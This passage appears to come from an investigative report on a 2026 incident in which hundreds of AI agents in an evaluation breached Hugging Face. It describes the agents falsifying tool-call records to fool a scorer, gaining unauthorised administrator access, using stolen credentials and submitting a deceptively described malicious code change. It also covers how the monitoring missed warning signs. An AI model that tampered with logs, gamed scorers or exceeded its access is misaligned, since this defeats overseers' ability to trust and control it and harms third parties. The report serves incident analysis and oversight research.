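| Messages elsewhere on the package server | Up to 5% of unsanctioned communication there | OpenAI's estimate, which the investigators found plausible but didn't check carefully |
| Messages on outside services | A small minority | Model scans of the transcripts |
| Agents with no transcript in the set | No author found for 1 message in 100 | Tracing from the board |
| Gaps within transcripts | Author but no matching action for 6 messages in 100 | Tracing from the board |
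| Activity before 7 July | Almost all of it | The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July and none of the earlier board's messages |

Wijk and colleagues conclude from the tracing test that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample doesn't quite justify that confidence, because one miss in 100 is also compatible with a true share just under 95%. The test also can't detect agents that communicated only through other channels, because all 100 messages came from the main board.

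Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended too early, and others lost recent steps when the agent's container (its isolated working environment) was reset. A reset also erased those steps from the agent's memory, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. The investigators could identify this gap because the board and the transcript were separate records.

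The copy of the board may also be unreliable. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages. The investigators never saw them succeed, but agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting the board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues consider significant alterations unlikely but can't rule them out.

### Reconstructing the time of each action

OpenTelemetry spans record when each tool call starts and ends. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times for the whole run, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the rest within the available time and computing budget.

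The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock. They estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 14:00 and later 14:30, they would assign 14:10 to an action a third of the way through the intervening steps. This method assumes that every step takes equally long, which is wrong if one of them is a 20-minute tool call.

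To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These tests mostly covered the easy parts of a transcript, because known times tend to cluster.

OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. Ten were moments when the agent had seen the time, and the investigators' figures for those were correct to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the investigators' estimates were correct to within a few minutes. This suggests that typical errors are small, but ten estimates are too few to show how often large errors occur.

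Errors of a few minutes in the estimated times hardly affect an hourly activity chart, but they matter when determining which agent acted first. The investigators credit one agent with the first widely shared method for falsifying tool-call results. Three others seem to have managed this earlier, but their estimated times may be wrong. Another apparent case dated from before the message board existed, and the investigators believe it is an error.

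### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool-call records that an agent deliberately falsified. In one, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows that it returned immediately with "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this. More extensive falsification would be harder to detect, so the investigators can't rule it out.

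The figure of 96 comes from a search by GPT-5.6 Sol that missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the board, so the true number is probably higher. If the search had a recall of 80%, for example, the true number would be 120. An earlier search for deception in general hadn't detected the falsified tool calls. The investigators discovered them while following up that search's results, and then ran a search specifically for tampering.

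According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. However, Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from those transcripts, or if OpenAI counts only changes to stored logs as tampering.

As the second possibility illustrates, a transcript can accurately record what an agent's tools returned and still be wrong about what the agent's computer did. Protecting the transcript from later edits wouldn't help, because it would have contained the false result from the start. Boundary recording could provide a second account of which commands ran, but some of these agents had taken control of the machine running their container, so the recorder would have to be somewhere they couldn't access.

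The chain of thought was more reliable on this point. The agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and they discussed this openly in their reasoning. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering. A search for agents that planned to manipulate the reasoning itself found none. The investigators aren't sure why, since a scorer with the full transcript could have read their reasoning too.

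### The cost of reading everything

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many contained millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words per minute would need 100 hours for one and 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work, for all 1,300. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens per minute, so a model could go through the same text in under seven minutes.

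The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits over the six days. That is about $300 per transcript, whereas AgentRx spent $0.18 on diagnosing a much shorter failed run. The difference also reflects how often the models read the material. The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every context window, listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
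2. A second GPT-5.6 Sol agent read the top-rated entries and a random sample of others, looked up some of the surrounding text and wrote a report.
3. The investigators read parts of these reports and checked selected passages against the transcripts.

The models wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators didn't have time to take in much of the output from three searches, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

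They also caught serious mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier of board messages often confused transcript tampering with scorer tampering, so the investigators merged the two categories.

The model's search for agents that considered alerting a person returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real, a precision of 30% to 60%. None of those agents alerted anyone. People could check the ten hits by hand but not everything the model had passed over, so the search's recall is unknown. Planting test passages and counting how many the search found could have given a rough estimate of recall.

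GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to describe events from the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warn that their anecdotes may therefore be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how well they coordinated.

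A more basic reason for caution was that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators were relying on a model that had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be off limits. They didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. An unrelated model from another company would have been a useful check on at least some of the searches.

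The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors. But without the models, they couldn't have investigated an incident of this size in the time they had.

Readers of the published report can check less than the investigators could. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, so they had to paraphrase the others, and it withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property.

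### What Hugging Face could establish from outside

Hugging Face investigated the same events without access to OpenAI's transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. It then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Running GLM 5.2 on its own hardware also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters.

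Hugging Face's later timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying it reconstructed them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. So the timeline drew on more than Hugging Face's own servers, but it was still independent of OpenAI's transcripts.

The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 7,677 actions on 11 July, 44% of the total. Traffic on the agents' message board peaked on the same day. The two accounts compare as follows:

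| Question | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's transcripts and board |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest day | 11 July | 11 July |
| End of access | 13 July | 13 July, when agents found that their credentials had stopped working |
| Number of agents | "An autonomous AI agent" | About 700 |
| Model | Unknown at first | Research model, about 95%; GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% |
| Aim | Material linked to the benchmarks | Mainly information about the scorer |

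Hugging Face was better placed to establish what the intruders had reached, and Wijk and colleagues relied partly on its timeline for those details. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) describes the damage to customers as the agents' access to the content of five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. The transcripts alone couldn't have established what the agents reached, since an agent's record may be incomplete or false.

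Hugging Face couldn't count the agents or identify their model from the evidence it had. When it disclosed the intrusion, it said the model was unknown, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted. Hundreds of agents that share tools and stolen credentials can look like one intruder from outside, and the message board that connected these agents was on OpenAI's side.

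Motives were also hard to infer from outside. The choice of datasets suggested that the agents wanted answers to their tasks, and OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap because another agent's transcript could reveal information about both the scorer and solutions.

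The public accounts changed as evidence came in. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach mentions an edit that replaced a stronger claim about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. He argues that such corrections are not failures if they are dated and explained.

### What OpenAI's monitoring noticed at the time

OpenAI's model-based monitor didn't cover these evaluations, but other systems and staff did notice trouble. OpenAI's technical report describes four occasions:

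| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no immediate response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to an ExploitGym evaluation and its message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
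| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package server, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the server offline and restricted access; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these signs. The June alert is the clearest example, because the responders had already found the message board. OpenAI says the incident response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communication even after the July outage. Agents set up a new board a day after the evaluations resumed.

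The attack on Hugging Face ended six days before an alert led OpenAI to it. The alert concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Without that separate attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

The two companies finally connected their investigations through details in both sets of records. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.
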